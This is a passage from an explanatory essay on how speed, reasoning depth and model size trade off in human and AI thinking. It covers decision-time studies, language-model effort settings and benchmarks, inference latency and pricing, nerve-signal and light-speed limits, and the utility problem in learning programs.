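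Able people might have had longer average times only because they reached the hard puzzles, since the puzzles become steadily harder and the test ends after five wrong answers in a row. The researchers therefore compared times on each puzzle separately. People with higher scores were faster to give a correct answer on the first eight puzzles but slower on the other sixteen.

This comparison does not show that slowness made anyone more accurate. It includes only correct answers, and someone who quickly guesses the right one counts as a fast solver. Lucky guesses probably make up a larger share of correct answers among weaker solvers, which would produce part of the same result.

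Optimal stopping can also produce it. In the following made-up example, the penalty for a mistake is 10 units of time for both people, the noise is 1, and each person uses the best threshold for each puzzle. The more able person gathers evidence faster on both puzzles.

| Puzzle and person | Rate of evidence A | Decision time | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, less able | 1 | 1.17 | 6.4% |
| Easy, abler | 3 | 0.28 | 0.6% |
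| Hard, less able | 0.1 | 0.06 | 49% |
| Hard, abler | 0.5 | 1.15 | 25% |

The less able person gives up on the hard puzzle almost at once, because more thought would hardly improve on a coin toss. The more able person makes some progress and so has a reason to continue. The same ability makes that person faster on the easy puzzle and more persistent on the hard one, so speed and depth are not competing, fixed traits of two kinds of mind here.

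To look for an explanation in the brain, Schirner and colleagues built computer models of 650 participants' brains, each fitted to scans of that person, and connected them to a simulated decision circuit. When activity in the model's regions was more synchronised, the circuit took longer to decide, combined more evidence and made fewer mistakes. If real brains work in the same way, a person's wiring may favour either quick or careful decisions. The scans themselves provide weaker evidence, because the average strength of connections between regions had a correlation of only 0.13 with individuals' solving times and almost none with their intelligence scores.

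### Thinking effort in language models

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so it thinks harder by writing more reasoning before it answers. Someone multiplying two four-digit numbers on paper does something similar, using each line to work out the next. The model can write down a partial result, use it in later steps, and try another approach if it finds a contradiction. Developers can train a model on its own long reasoning so that it needs to write less reasoning later.

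Many developers now let users choose how much a model reasons. Comparisons between these effort settings come close to a controlled experiment on the trade-off between speed and depth, because only the amount of reasoning changes. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at five settings on its Intelligence Index, a collection of tests in science, coding, general knowledge and office work. The figures come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*.

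| Effort | Score | Minutes per task | Output tokens for the whole index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 10.3 million |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 | 18.2 million |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 25.6 million |
| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 | 32.3 million |
| Maximum | 57 | 19.2 | 54.3 million |

The model wrote 45 to 49 tokens a second at every setting, so the longer waits came almost entirely from greater depth, not slower steps. Moving from low to medium effort added 9 points for about 8 million extra tokens, while moving from medium to maximum added only 5 points for 36 million more. The tests may explain part of this drop in returns, since extra reasoning cannot help with questions the model already answers correctly or with facts it never learned.

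Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had a similar curve. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that its token use rose elevenfold, from 13.1 million at the lowest setting to 143.7 million at the highest, while its score rose from 58 to 66. The last step, from extra-high to maximum effort, added one point and raised the cost of a task from $2.72 to $3.76. The firm has since revised the index, so these scores are not comparable with Astra's. On some tests there was little left to gain. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Opus 5 solved 97.5% of one set of abstract puzzles at both high and maximum effort, and on a harder set it rose only from 88.3% to 90.4%.

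ARC Prize, a group that designs tests of reasoning, found a much steeper curve on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. It consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out by playing. In the standard set-up, a model can carry notes from one move to the next but loses the rest of its reasoning. In a second set-up, the software keeps that reasoning too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results and the total costs.

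| Effort | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In the standard set-up, the model's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. When it could build on its earlier reasoning, it solved nearly everything at every effort setting. On the games it solved in both set-ups, it also finished about 3.7 times as fast and used about half as many tokens. Much of its reasoning in the standard set-up had therefore gone into working out things it had already worked out. The model had been well inside the frontier between speed and score, since a change in the surrounding software improved both.

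The costs are surprising too, because maximum effort was the cheapest setting in both columns. A player that thinks longer before each move can waste fewer moves, and because the model has to process the game again at every move, this can reduce the total work. The saving may benefit a user who gives the model a long project, but not one who wants a single quick reply.

### Exchanging training for thinking

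A developer can also improve answers by using more computation for training. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones made the first careful measurement of how far training and thinking can replace each other. He trained programs to play Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. The programs learned by playing against themselves and searched through possible continuations before each move. A program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one fifteenth of the computation per game. This trade-off held until the program was hardly searching at all.

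A developer trains a program once, but the program has to search again every time someone uses it. Suppose one program needs 1,000 units of computation for training and 15 for each game. By Jones's rate, an equally strong one would need 10,000 units for training and 1 per game. The extra 9,000 units of training save 14 units per game, so the second program uses less computation in total after about 643 games. A developer with millions of users has good reason to train more, while a researcher with one very hard question may do better to train less and let the program search for longer.

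Hex is convenient to study because its rules are exact and a program can search its positions. Later work found a similar trade-off in language models. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave a small model extra computation for mathematics problems, which it used to make more attempts or revise earlier ones. On problems it could already solve some of the time, it outperformed a model about 14 times its size when both had the same total computation. On the hardest problems, extra thinking helped very little, and additional training was a better use of computation.

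No comparable exchange rate is available for the best current models, partly because their makers keep the necessary figures secret. OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's size, for instance. Comparing successive models gives some idea of how fast the best ones improve. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, at maximum effort, Astra scored 6 points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an earlier version of the index. Astra gains roughly as much by going from medium to maximum effort, although the two gains were measured on different versions of the index. Waiting for the new model could therefore have given a user a similar improvement without making each answer slower.

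### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Even with unlimited time, more thought does not always help. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. One type of question described a person with an apple and an orange, added an irrelevant probability about the variety of the apple, and asked how many fruits the person had. The Claude models of the time became more distracted by such details the longer they reasoned. OpenAI's models were better at ignoring the distractions but tended to apply a standard solution when a question resembled a famous puzzle. In another task, models had to predict students' grades from their habits. As they reasoned for longer, some relied less on hours of study, which was a good predictor, and more on habits that sounded plausible but predicted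 little. Giving the models worked examples largely corrected this.

The drift-diffusion model allows for errors of this kind. In the version described so far, the evidence points towards the correct answer on average, so a patient person could make errors as rare as they liked. Bogacz and colleagues also analyse a version in which the rate A varies between questions, following a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. On some questions A is negative, and the evidence points towards the wrong answer on average. However long the person takes, the error rate can't fall below the share of such questions, Φ(−m/s), which is 2.3% if m is twice s.

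Taking longer over the misleading questions makes errors more likely. If A is −1 and c is 1, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 increases the error rate from 88% to 98%. A person who answers hastily is sometimes right by luck, but this becomes less likely the longer they follow the misleading evidence. Much the same applies to a model that has mistaken an easy question for a famous puzzle.

More reasoning still sometimes lowers newer models' scores. Without any reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up, twice its score at low effort. The drop disappeared when the software preserved the model's reasoning, so the cause may have been how the model used its notes, not the reasoning itself. Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5.1 did best on a later version of the Intelligence Index at extra-high effort, not maximum. Astra's score on the index never fell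 as effort increased, and Artificial Analysis reported that all its settings from low to maximum were on the frontier between score and tokens, so none of them merely wasted computation. However, the index averages over many kinds of question, so a model's score can rise even when more reasoning makes some of its answers worse. Overthinking now looks more like an exception that developers can reduce than a general limit on depth.

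### What speed alone can replace

If a model gives better answers when it has more time, a faster model should give better answers in the same time, because it can take more steps. Chips that generate tokens faster would then make a model more intelligent for practical purposes. The computer scientist Toby Walsh disagreed, writing in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that "speed alone does not bring increased intelligence". In what he called the "fast thinking dog" argument, a dog whose brain ran much faster would still be a dog and would be unlikely to play chess.

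Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that most intelligence tests have time limits, so a faster mind would score higher. A dog with thousands of years of training might also learn to play decent chess, Yampolskiy argued, because its neurons form a network much like a person's and animals have learned some sign language and simple arithmetic. Yampolskiy also mentioned a man who had near-normal abilities despite missing most of his brain, which suggests that ability depends less on particular brain structures than one might think. Similarly, an Intel 286, a 1980s processor, is too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if it ran fast enough. Yampolskiy acknowledged that nobody can settle the matter without an accurate simulation of a dog.

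The processor is the most useful of these examples because it shows that speed helps only when there is already a method that leads to the answer. A 286 running a speech-recognition program has such a method, and its only problem is that it is too slow to finish in time. The dog has no such method for chess. In the drift-diffusion model, its drift rate is zero, so thinking faster leaves its error rate at one half. Thousands of years of training might change that, but then the dog would have improved by learning and not just by thinking faster. It would also need thousands of years' worth of chess lessons, which a faster brain would not provide.

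Timed tests support Yampolskiy less than they seem to. Speed can raise a person's score on a timed test, but the extra correct answers come from questions the person could have solved anyway with more time. Yampolskiy had earlier drawn a related distinction, that more memory or a faster processor improves almost any system but does not make it better at improving itself. Yampolskiy thought that would generally require new algorithms.

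Marcus Hutter, who studies mathematical theories of intelligence, distinguished a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). If a computer running an entire simulated society became a thousand times faster, that would be a speed explosion. The inhabitants would notice nothing, because their clocks, conversations and surroundings would all speed up equally. Outside observers would see a thousand years of the society's history pass in one year, but no inhabitant would have become more intelligent.

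If instead the mind speeds up but the world around it does not, the mind has more time to think between events and can make better decisions. The formula for a fixed deadline gives the size of the effect in a simple case. With A and c at 1, a person who has to answer after one unit of time is wrong 16% of the time. A person whose mind runs four times as fast is wrong only 2.3% of the time, because they can do four units' worth of thinking before the deadline. A surgeon facing sudden bleeding or a driver about to skid would benefit greatly from this. A mathematician with no deadline would only reach the same proof sooner.

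Speed can therefore replace depth completely if the work consists of thinking and the system has a method that makes progress. Speed can't supply a missing method, and it makes a misleading one fail sooner. Between these extremes, how much speed helps depends on how steeply the time needed rises as answers get better.

### Steep costs and small advantages

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that the computation needed for better answers rises so steeply that it limits intelligence itself. Intelligent decisions depend on predicting the future, and small errors in a prediction grow as it reaches further ahead. Reducing them takes exponentially more computation, and beyond some point the uncertainty is so great that more computation does not help. Kaj Sotala quotes this argument in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016).

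Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, and the forecast is useless once the error is 1,000 times its starting size. The forecast then lasts about ten days, since ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Each additional ten days requires making the initial error another 1,000 times smaller. Thinking faster doesn't extend the forecast if the extra precision has to come from more measurements.

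Sotala accepts that such limits exist but doubts that people are near them. The evidence comes from a forecasting tournament with questions such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date. The best participants, known as superforecasters, had no special expertise in most of the subjects, yet they beat professional intelligence analysts who could read classified reports. Their forecasts for events 300 days away were more accurate than other participants' forecasts for events 100 days away. They had ordinary human brains and public information, so better methods alone had roughly tripled how far ahead they could forecast with the same accuracy. Sotala also cites an earlier study that supports Lawrence, in which experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of people who simply read newspapers. Better thinking seems to let people forecast considerably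 further ahead, but still only up to a limit.

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, answers critics other than Lawrence. They had argued that many important problems become so much harder as they grow that even a far superior AI could solve only slightly larger ones. Branwen's first reply is that the complexity results behind this argument often concern perfect solutions in the worst case, which people rarely need. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the task is to find the shortest route through a list of cities, and guaranteeing a perfect answer can quickly become far harder as cities are added. But by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. As with the dots on the screen, most of the effort goes into removing the last few errors.

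The second reply is that a small advantage can decide an outcome. Branwen's example is a match between Magnus Carlsen, at his peak rating of 2,882, and a 2016 chess program rated 3,358. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94% per game. If it won each game with that probability, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. The example exaggerates slightly, because an expected score counts a draw as half a win and top players draw often. A 94% score is also not a small advantage. A player who wins 55% of games, with no draws, would win only 59% of five-game matches and about 84% of 101-game matches. Small advantages become decisive only over many repetitions or when the winner takes the whole prize.

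Lawrence and Branwen can both be right, because Lawrence is concerned with how much work a better answer takes and Branwen with how much it is worth. The disagreement matters most where nobody is competing. A company that forecasts demand slightly better than its rivals may take the whole market, but how well a cancer drug works does not depend on whether its designers were cleverer than another team. For research, Branwen's strongest example is a chain of steps whose results multiply. If a project has ten stages and a system does each of them 10% better, the output rises by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. This requires an improvement at every stage, including those where the system is waiting for a measurement or lacks a fact that more thinking time will not provide.

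## Why larger models and larger brains run more slowly

Longer reasoning adds steps of thought, whereas a larger model takes longer over each step. Greater breadth therefore reduces speed, mostly because of the time spent moving data rather than doing arithmetic.

### Writing one token

A language model is a stack of layers, often 80 or more, and every token has to pass through all of them in order. For each layer, the chips read that layer's parameters from memory and multiply them by the previous layer's output. If several chips share a layer, they then exchange the results they need for the next one. The software can't pick a token and start on the next until the last layer is finished.

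Reading a model's parameters usually takes much longer than multiplying them. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes. Suppose a chip reads 3.5 trillion bytes a second, slightly more than Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip. Even if the whole model fitted in the chip's memory, reading it would take 40 milliseconds. The 140 billion arithmetic operations for one token take about 0.14 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. The small, fast memory beside those units holds only a tiny part of the model, so the chip has to read everything again for each token and would write 25 tokens a second.

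Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* counts two delays in addition to the time for reading and arithmetic. These are the time to send data between chips and a fixed delay for starting each operation. The fixed delay can be long. With one common method, the chips in an H100 server need 30 microseconds to combine their results, even if the result is a single byte.

### Spreading a model over more chips

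Twenty-five chips can each read a twenty-fifth of the model at the same time, which cuts the reading time from 40 milliseconds to 1.6, but they also have to exchange results. Suppose the model has 80 layers, the chips exchange results four times per layer, and a message from one chip to the next takes one microsecond. If engineers arrange N chips in a square grid, each exchange involves a row or column of √N chips and takes about 2(√N − 1) messages, one after another. With 25 chips, that is eight messages in each of 320 exchanges, so communication takes 2.56 milliseconds per token.

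| Chips | Reading (ms) | Communication (ms) | Delay per token (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 25 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.64 | 10.6 | 94 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 1.28 | 5.7 | 175 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2.56 | 4.2 | 240 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.76 | 6.2 | 162 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 12.16 | 12.3 | 82 |

The first few chips speed the model up a lot, but it runs slower on 400 chips than on four. Cerebras (2026), which sells a rival kind of chip, describes the same pattern, in which each added chip slows the exchanges between chips and leaves less work to divide. Adding ordinary chips therefore can't speed up a single stream of text indefinitely.

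### The square-root rule

The same calculation gives a general rule for how size affects speed. Let m be the time one chip needs to read the whole model (40 milliseconds in the example), and let a be the time for one message in every exchange (320 microseconds). With N chips,

delay per token = 2a(√N − 1) + m/N.

Adding chips stops helping when the extra communication cancels the saving in reading time, which happens when a/√N = m/N². The best number of chips is therefore (m/a)^(2/3), and the shortest possible delay is

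3 a^(2/3) m^(1/3) − 2a.

The first term dominates for large models. Memory speed affects only m, so the delay is inversely proportional to the cube root of memory speed, and halving the delay requires memory that is eight times as fast.

Size affects the delay in two ways. The delay grows with the cube root of the reading time m, which is proportional to the number of parameters. Larger models also tend to have more layers, which means more exchanges. If the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the number of parameters, as it roughly did in one well-known family of models, then a^(2/3) grows with the sixth root. Together, these two effects make the delay per token grow with the square root of the number of parameters, since 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2.

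If the example model were four times larger, with 280 billion parameters and about 113 layers, one chip would need 160 milliseconds to read it, and *a* would rise to 0.45 milliseconds. The best number of chips would be 50, and the delay would be 8.7 milliseconds instead of 4.2, so the model would write 115 tokens a second instead of 240. Each token would take about four times as much chip time, because the model would occupy twice as many chips for about twice as long.

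The delay also depends on the model's shape. Keeping 80 layers and making each one wider would increase the delay by a factor of about 1.7. Keeping the width and quadrupling the number of layers would increase it fourfold, because layers run one after another.

Measurements fit the square-root rule quite well. Google's engineers found that the shortest delays for three versions of their PaLM model, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Scaling up from the smallest model, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. But these models date from 2022, and outsiders can't repeat the test on the best current models without knowing their sizes.

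The rule assumes that engineers choose the best number of chips, that the text is short, that the network can carry any amount of data and that the model uses all its parameters for every token. The last assumption is false for many newer models, which contain groups of parameters called experts and use only a few experts for each token. This reduces both the number of parameters that must be read and the amount of arithmetic. Serving many users together removes much of the saving in reading. If each token uses a random eighth of the experts, one token from each of 32 users will together require nearly 99% of them.

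Speculative decoding loosens the serial constraint. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and because the large model then has existing text to check, it can check all the guesses in one pass. If several guesses are right, the chips have read the large model's parameters once for several tokens instead of once for each. Epoch AI found that this can double the speed of a large model without raising the cost or lowering the quality of its answers. However, the gain is one-off, and a larger model is still slower than a smaller one when both use speculative decoding.

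### Sharing the chips among users

Reading 140 gigabytes to write one token is wasteful, so companies process many users' texts together. The chips read each parameter once and use it for everyone's next token. This greatly lowers the cost per token, but it slows each user's output because the chips must also read stored results from every user's earlier text. With enough users, this takes longer than reading the parameters.

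Suppose the 25 chips serve the original 70-billion-parameter model, and each conversation adds one gigabyte of stored results. The table assumes that the chips do arithmetic while they read data, and that messages between chips take no longer when they carry more data.

| Users served together | Delay per token (ms) | Tokens per second for each user | Chip time per token (chip-ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
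| 1 | 4.2 | 240 | 104 |
| 140 | 5.8 | 174 | 1.0 |
| 560 | 10.6 | 95 | 0.47 |
| 1,400 | 20.2 | 50 | 0.36 |

Serving 140 users at once instead of one makes each token about 100 times cheaper and reduces each user's speed by only about a quarter. Going from 140 users to 1,400 cuts the cost per token by another factor of 2.9, but it also cuts each user's speed by a factor of 3.5. A company can therefore use the same model on the same chips to sell both a slow, cheap service and a fast, expensive one.

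### What customers pay for speed

Several companies sell the same model at different speeds, so their prices show roughly how much extra speed costs. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra at four prices. The three lower prices come from OpenAI, and the highest comes from *最高每秒 300 个词元* (2026), by the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI's *Fast mode* gives the speed-up for the Fast service, and Artificial Analysis measured the standard speed at 54 tokens a second.

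| Astra service | Speed | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Batch or Flex, for work that can wait | lower priority | $25 |
| Standard | about 54 tokens a second | $50 |
| Fast | up to 2.5 times standard | $100 |
| Ultrafast | up to 6 times standard | $300 |

Each further gain in speed costs more than the last. A customer pays twice the standard price for up to 2.5 times the standard speed, and triple that price for another factor of 2.4. The invented example has the same pattern.

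Prices also reflect profit, demand and competition, so they can change while the speed-up stays the same. When Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it was 2.5 times as fast as standard and up to six times as expensive, at $150 per million output tokens instead of $25, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. By July, the same speed-up on Claude Opus 5 cost double the standard price, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* reported. The standard price had not changed, so the price of fast output had fallen by two-thirds in five months. Better software, more chips or a smaller profit margin could each explain the drop. Anthropic's *Fast mode* also lists double the standard price for Claude Fable 5.2, at $80 instead of $40.

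In all these cases the customer gets the same model. Anthropic says fast mode only runs it in a different configuration, which produces text faster but doesn't make it start sooner.

Speed differences between models are harder to attribute to size alone. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranked Mercury 2 as the fastest model in July 2026, at 939 tokens a second, and Claude Opus 5 as the most capable. Opus 5 ran at 52.8 tokens a second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The gap may partly reflect size, but Mercury 2 also works differently, refining many tokens at once instead of writing them one by one. Companies also choose how many users share their chips, which can hide the effect of size. In *Fast mode for API Customers*, OpenAI promises at least 80 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol but only 70 for the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra.

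### Whether Ultrafast removes the trade-off

Until recently, people who wanted very fast answers usually had to accept a weaker model. Early in 2026, for example, OpenAI released Codex-Spark, a smaller version of its programming model built for speed. In August, it introduced Ultrafast, a service that ran the full GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a future in which speed no longer requires giving up intelligence. Er (2026), writing for Cerebras, which supplies the hardware, says more bluntly in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* that the service "resolves this tradeoff".

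Chipmakers normally cut a silicon wafer into many chips, but Cerebras uses the whole wafer as one chip. Its 900,000 cores have 44 gigabytes of memory directly beside them. The model's parameters stay in this memory, which delivers 21 million billion bytes a second, 6,000 times as much as the memory of the chip in the example. A large model needs more than 44 gigabytes, so each wafer holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next wafer. Cerebras reports that Sol runs with the same parameters and numerical precision as on ordinary chips.

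If that is right, Ultrafast gives a customer more speed without a weaker model. But the gain came from Cerebras's new hardware design, and larger models still run more slowly on that hardware. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each would need 46 wafers, and every token would pass through all of them in turn. More wafers make room for more layers or more users, but they don't speed up one user's text. Cerebras also serves open models, whose parameters anyone can download, at thousands of tokens a second on its own hardware. If those models are smaller than Sol, as seems likely, a builder who needs the most speed still has a reason to choose a smaller model.

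Part of the trade-off also shifted to limited availability. When OpenAI launched Sol's Ultrafast service, it published no price and offered the service only to selected customers, as Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) noted. OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* gives limited capacity as a reason. OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras covers 750 megawatts of computing capacity, but that capacity arrives in stages until 2028.

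The later Ultrafast service for Astra does have a price. For $300, a customer can buy six million output tokens at standard speed or one million at Ultrafast speed. A single standard stream, at 50 tokens a second, takes about 33 hours to write six million tokens. An Ultrafast stream, at 300 tokens a second, writes one million in less than an hour. The customer gets the same model six times as fast but can afford only a sixth as much reasoning, so on this budget the trade-off is between speed and depth rather than speed and breadth.

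Whole tasks also speed up by less than the headline figure. In Cerebras's own tests, Sol on Ultrafast finished professional tasks, such as legal and financial documents, 5.6 times as fast as standard Sol, and difficult exam questions 6.9 times as fast. If writing tokens became 14 times faster, it must have taken about 88% of the original time on the professional tasks, with the rest spent on things like running tools. Even infinitely fast writing would then make those tasks only about 8.7 times faster. The model may instead have rarely reached its top speed. Diario TI pointed out that OpenAI had not published enough about its method to show how often it did.

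Frontier models have nevertheless become faster quickly, and not only because of unusual hardware. Astra's Ultrafast service runs on Nvidia's ordinary Blackwell chips at up to eight times standard speed in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) quotes an OpenAI executive who credits the company's own AI models with helping to optimise the software. OpenAI added GPT-6.1 Sol to the service in October, at up to 300 tokens a second, according to *OpenAI开发者工具升级* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* now lists Ultrafast for both models.

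Some new models improve in several ways at once. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 generates tokens up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, costs 20% less and scores higher on benchmarks. Anthropic did not have to choose between speed and quality in this case, though it may have given up something that these figures don't measure.

### Nerve fibres

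A brain's connections both store what it has learned and do the computing, so it has no separate memory to read from. In this respect it is closer to a Cerebras wafer than to an ordinary chip. Delays grow with brain size because signals have farther to go, and nerve signals are slow. They travel at around one metre a second in the thinnest fibres and about 100 metres a second in the fastest.

How fast a nerve fibre carries signals depends on its thickness and insulation. Many fibres have a fatty coating called myelin, which lets the signal jump from one gap in the coating to the next. In these fibres, speed is roughly proportional to diameter, so doubling the speed takes about four times the cross-sectional area. In bare fibres, speed grows only with the square root of the diameter, so doubling the speed takes four times the diameter and 16 times the area. Thicker fibres also take more energy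 to build and maintain, and a thicker bare fibre uses more energy per signal because it has more membrane to charge.

Suppose a typical coated fibre carries signals at six metres a second and runs 12 centimetres from one side of the brain to the other. A signal takes 20 milliseconds to cross. In a brain twice as wide with the same kind of fibre, it takes 40. Making every fibre twice as thick would double the signal speed and restore the original delay. But each fibre would then be twice as long with four times the cross-section, so it would take up eight times the volume. The larger brain also has eight times the volume, so it would have room for only as many fibres as before. It can use the extra space to add connections or to keep the original delay, but it can't fully do both.

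The wiring of larger mammals' brains is a compromise in which most long fibres stay thin, while a small number become much thicker and carry urgent signals. A large brain can also do more of its work in local regions, so fewer signals have to cross it.

Brain size varies too little between people for this delay to affect their speed of thinking much. A brain with 20% more volume than another is only about 6% wider, which adds just over a millisecond to the 20 milliseconds a signal might take to cross it. People take hundreds of milliseconds to press a button in response to a cue. The trade-off between size and speed limits how large a brain can grow, but it does not explain why some people think faster than others. It is therefore compatible with the finding that people who react faster also tend to score higher on intelligence tests.

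### The speed of light and the problem of heat

Computers send signals far faster than nerves do, but no signal can travel faster than light, which covers 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. The table gives the shortest possible time for a signal to cross machines of different sizes. The last column shows how many times a processor's clock ticks in that time, at three billion ticks a second.

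| Machine | Width | Shortest crossing time | Processor steps during the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 3 cm | 0.1 nanoseconds | 0.3 |
| Building | 100 m | 0.33 microseconds | 1,000 |
| Earth-sized computer | 12,700 km | 42 milliseconds | 127 million |
| Jupiter-sized computer | 140,000 km | 0.47 seconds | 1.4 billion |

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, so real delays would be about 50% longer, even without switches.

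Measured in ordinary time, these limits allow for very large computers. In the example above, a nerve signal takes 20 milliseconds to cross a brain. Light travels 6,000 kilometres in that time, so a computer almost half as wide as the Earth could pass a message from one side to the other as quickly as a human brain does.

The limit is much tighter when measured in the machine's own steps. A nerve cell takes about a millisecond to fire, so it could fire about 20 times while a signal crosses the brain. In the Earth-sized computer, each processor would complete 127 million steps before a signal arrived from the far side. Its parts could think quickly on their own, but thinking together would be slow because they would have to wait for one another's signals. Anders Sandberg worked through designs for planet-sized computers in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999) and found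 that such delays were among the main constraints.

The example model's chips exchange results 320 times per token. If every exchange had to cross a 100-metre building once, light-speed delay would add 0.11 milliseconds to each token, which would still allow more than 9,000 tokens a second. If every exchange had to cross the Earth-sized computer, a single token would take almost 14 seconds, so it would be better to keep each stream of text in one small region and run many streams at once.

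Packing components closer together shortens the distances between them but makes it harder to remove heat. If engineers double a machine's width, height and depth and fill it with the same components at the same density, it produces eight times as much heat but has only four times as much surface to release it, so twice as much heat has to pass through each square metre. Engineers can pipe coolant through the middle, slow the components down or space them out, but coolant takes up room, and spacing the components out lengthens the distances again.

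More efficient components would ease this problem, and they are physically possible. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, more than 200 million times that minimum. Each operation erases many bits, so the room for improvement is smaller than this ratio suggests, but it is still large.

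Distance does not yet limit the speed of language models either. Even at 750 tokens a second, GPT-5.6 Sol takes 1.3 milliseconds per token, long enough for light to cross a 100-metre building 4,000 times.

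## Knowing more against reasoning better

A large store of knowledge could slow a mind down even if every signal arrived instantly, because the mind has to find the few things it knows that are relevant. AI researchers ran into this problem in the 1980s with programs designed to become faster by learning from experience.

### Rules that slowed a program down

One of these programs, PRODIGY, solved puzzles such as stacking blocks or moving a robot between rooms. It searched for a solution by trying an action, checking the result and going back when it got stuck. After solving a problem, it analyzed why some of its choices had succeeded or failed and stored the explanation as a rule, such as never to pick up a block while already holding one. The rule let it skip that dead end in later problems.

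Steven Minton, who developed PRODIGY's learning method, found that learning could make the program slower. At every step of a search, PRODIGY had to check all its rules to see which applied. With enough rules, checking them took more time than they saved in searching. Researchers call this the utility problem. Kennedy and De Jong (2003), in *Characteristics of Long-term Learning in Soar*, list experiments in which PRODIGY and similar programs slowed down after as few as 9, 20, 52 or 100 problems. Gratch and DeJong report in *COMPOSER* that learning could make PRODIGY up to ten times slower than it was with no learned rules. PRODIGY estimated how useful a rule would be partly from a single example, and it ignored how rules affected one another. If two rules eliminate the same dead end, the second saves nothing but still takes time to check.

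Minton's remedy was to keep a rule only if the total time it saved exceeded the total time spent testing whether it applied, a principle set out in *Acquiring effective search control rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987). PRODIGY simplified each new rule to make it quicker to check, then monitored it on further problems and discarded it if it took more time than it saved. *Book Review* (Zito-Wolf, 1991), an assessment of Minton's work, reported that only about 20% of the rules survived. With these rules, PRODIGY solved problems two to three times as fast as before in three domains, almost matching the gain from rules that people had written by hand. Its initial estimates of which rules would help were unreliable, however. In one set of problems, it estimated that 69 rules would be useful, but measurements confirmed only 19 of them.

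### When a rule pays for itself

Suppose a rule takes 0.02 milliseconds to check at each step and saves 10 milliseconds of searching whenever it applies. If it applies at one step in 100, it saves an average of 0.1 milliseconds per step, five times as long as the check takes. If it applies at one step in 1,000, it saves an average of only 0.01 milliseconds per step, so checking it slows the program down. The time saved equals the time spent checking when the rule applies at one step in 500.

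A rule that saves time at first can also stop doing so because of rules added later. In this invented example, a program without rules needs 1,000 steps of one millisecond each to solve a problem. Rules reduce the number of steps, but not below 20, the length of the solution.

| Rules | Steps | Time per step (ms) | Total time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 200 | 2 | 400 |
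| 200 | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 21 | 525 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 101 | 2,020 |

With 5,000 rules, the program never takes a wrong step, and it is still twice as slow as when it knew nothing. Francis and Ram, in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*, give the general condition. Let N be the number of steps without rules and n the number with them, let o be the basic time per step, and let r be the time to check all the rules once. Learning slows the program down if

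(N − n) × o < n × r.

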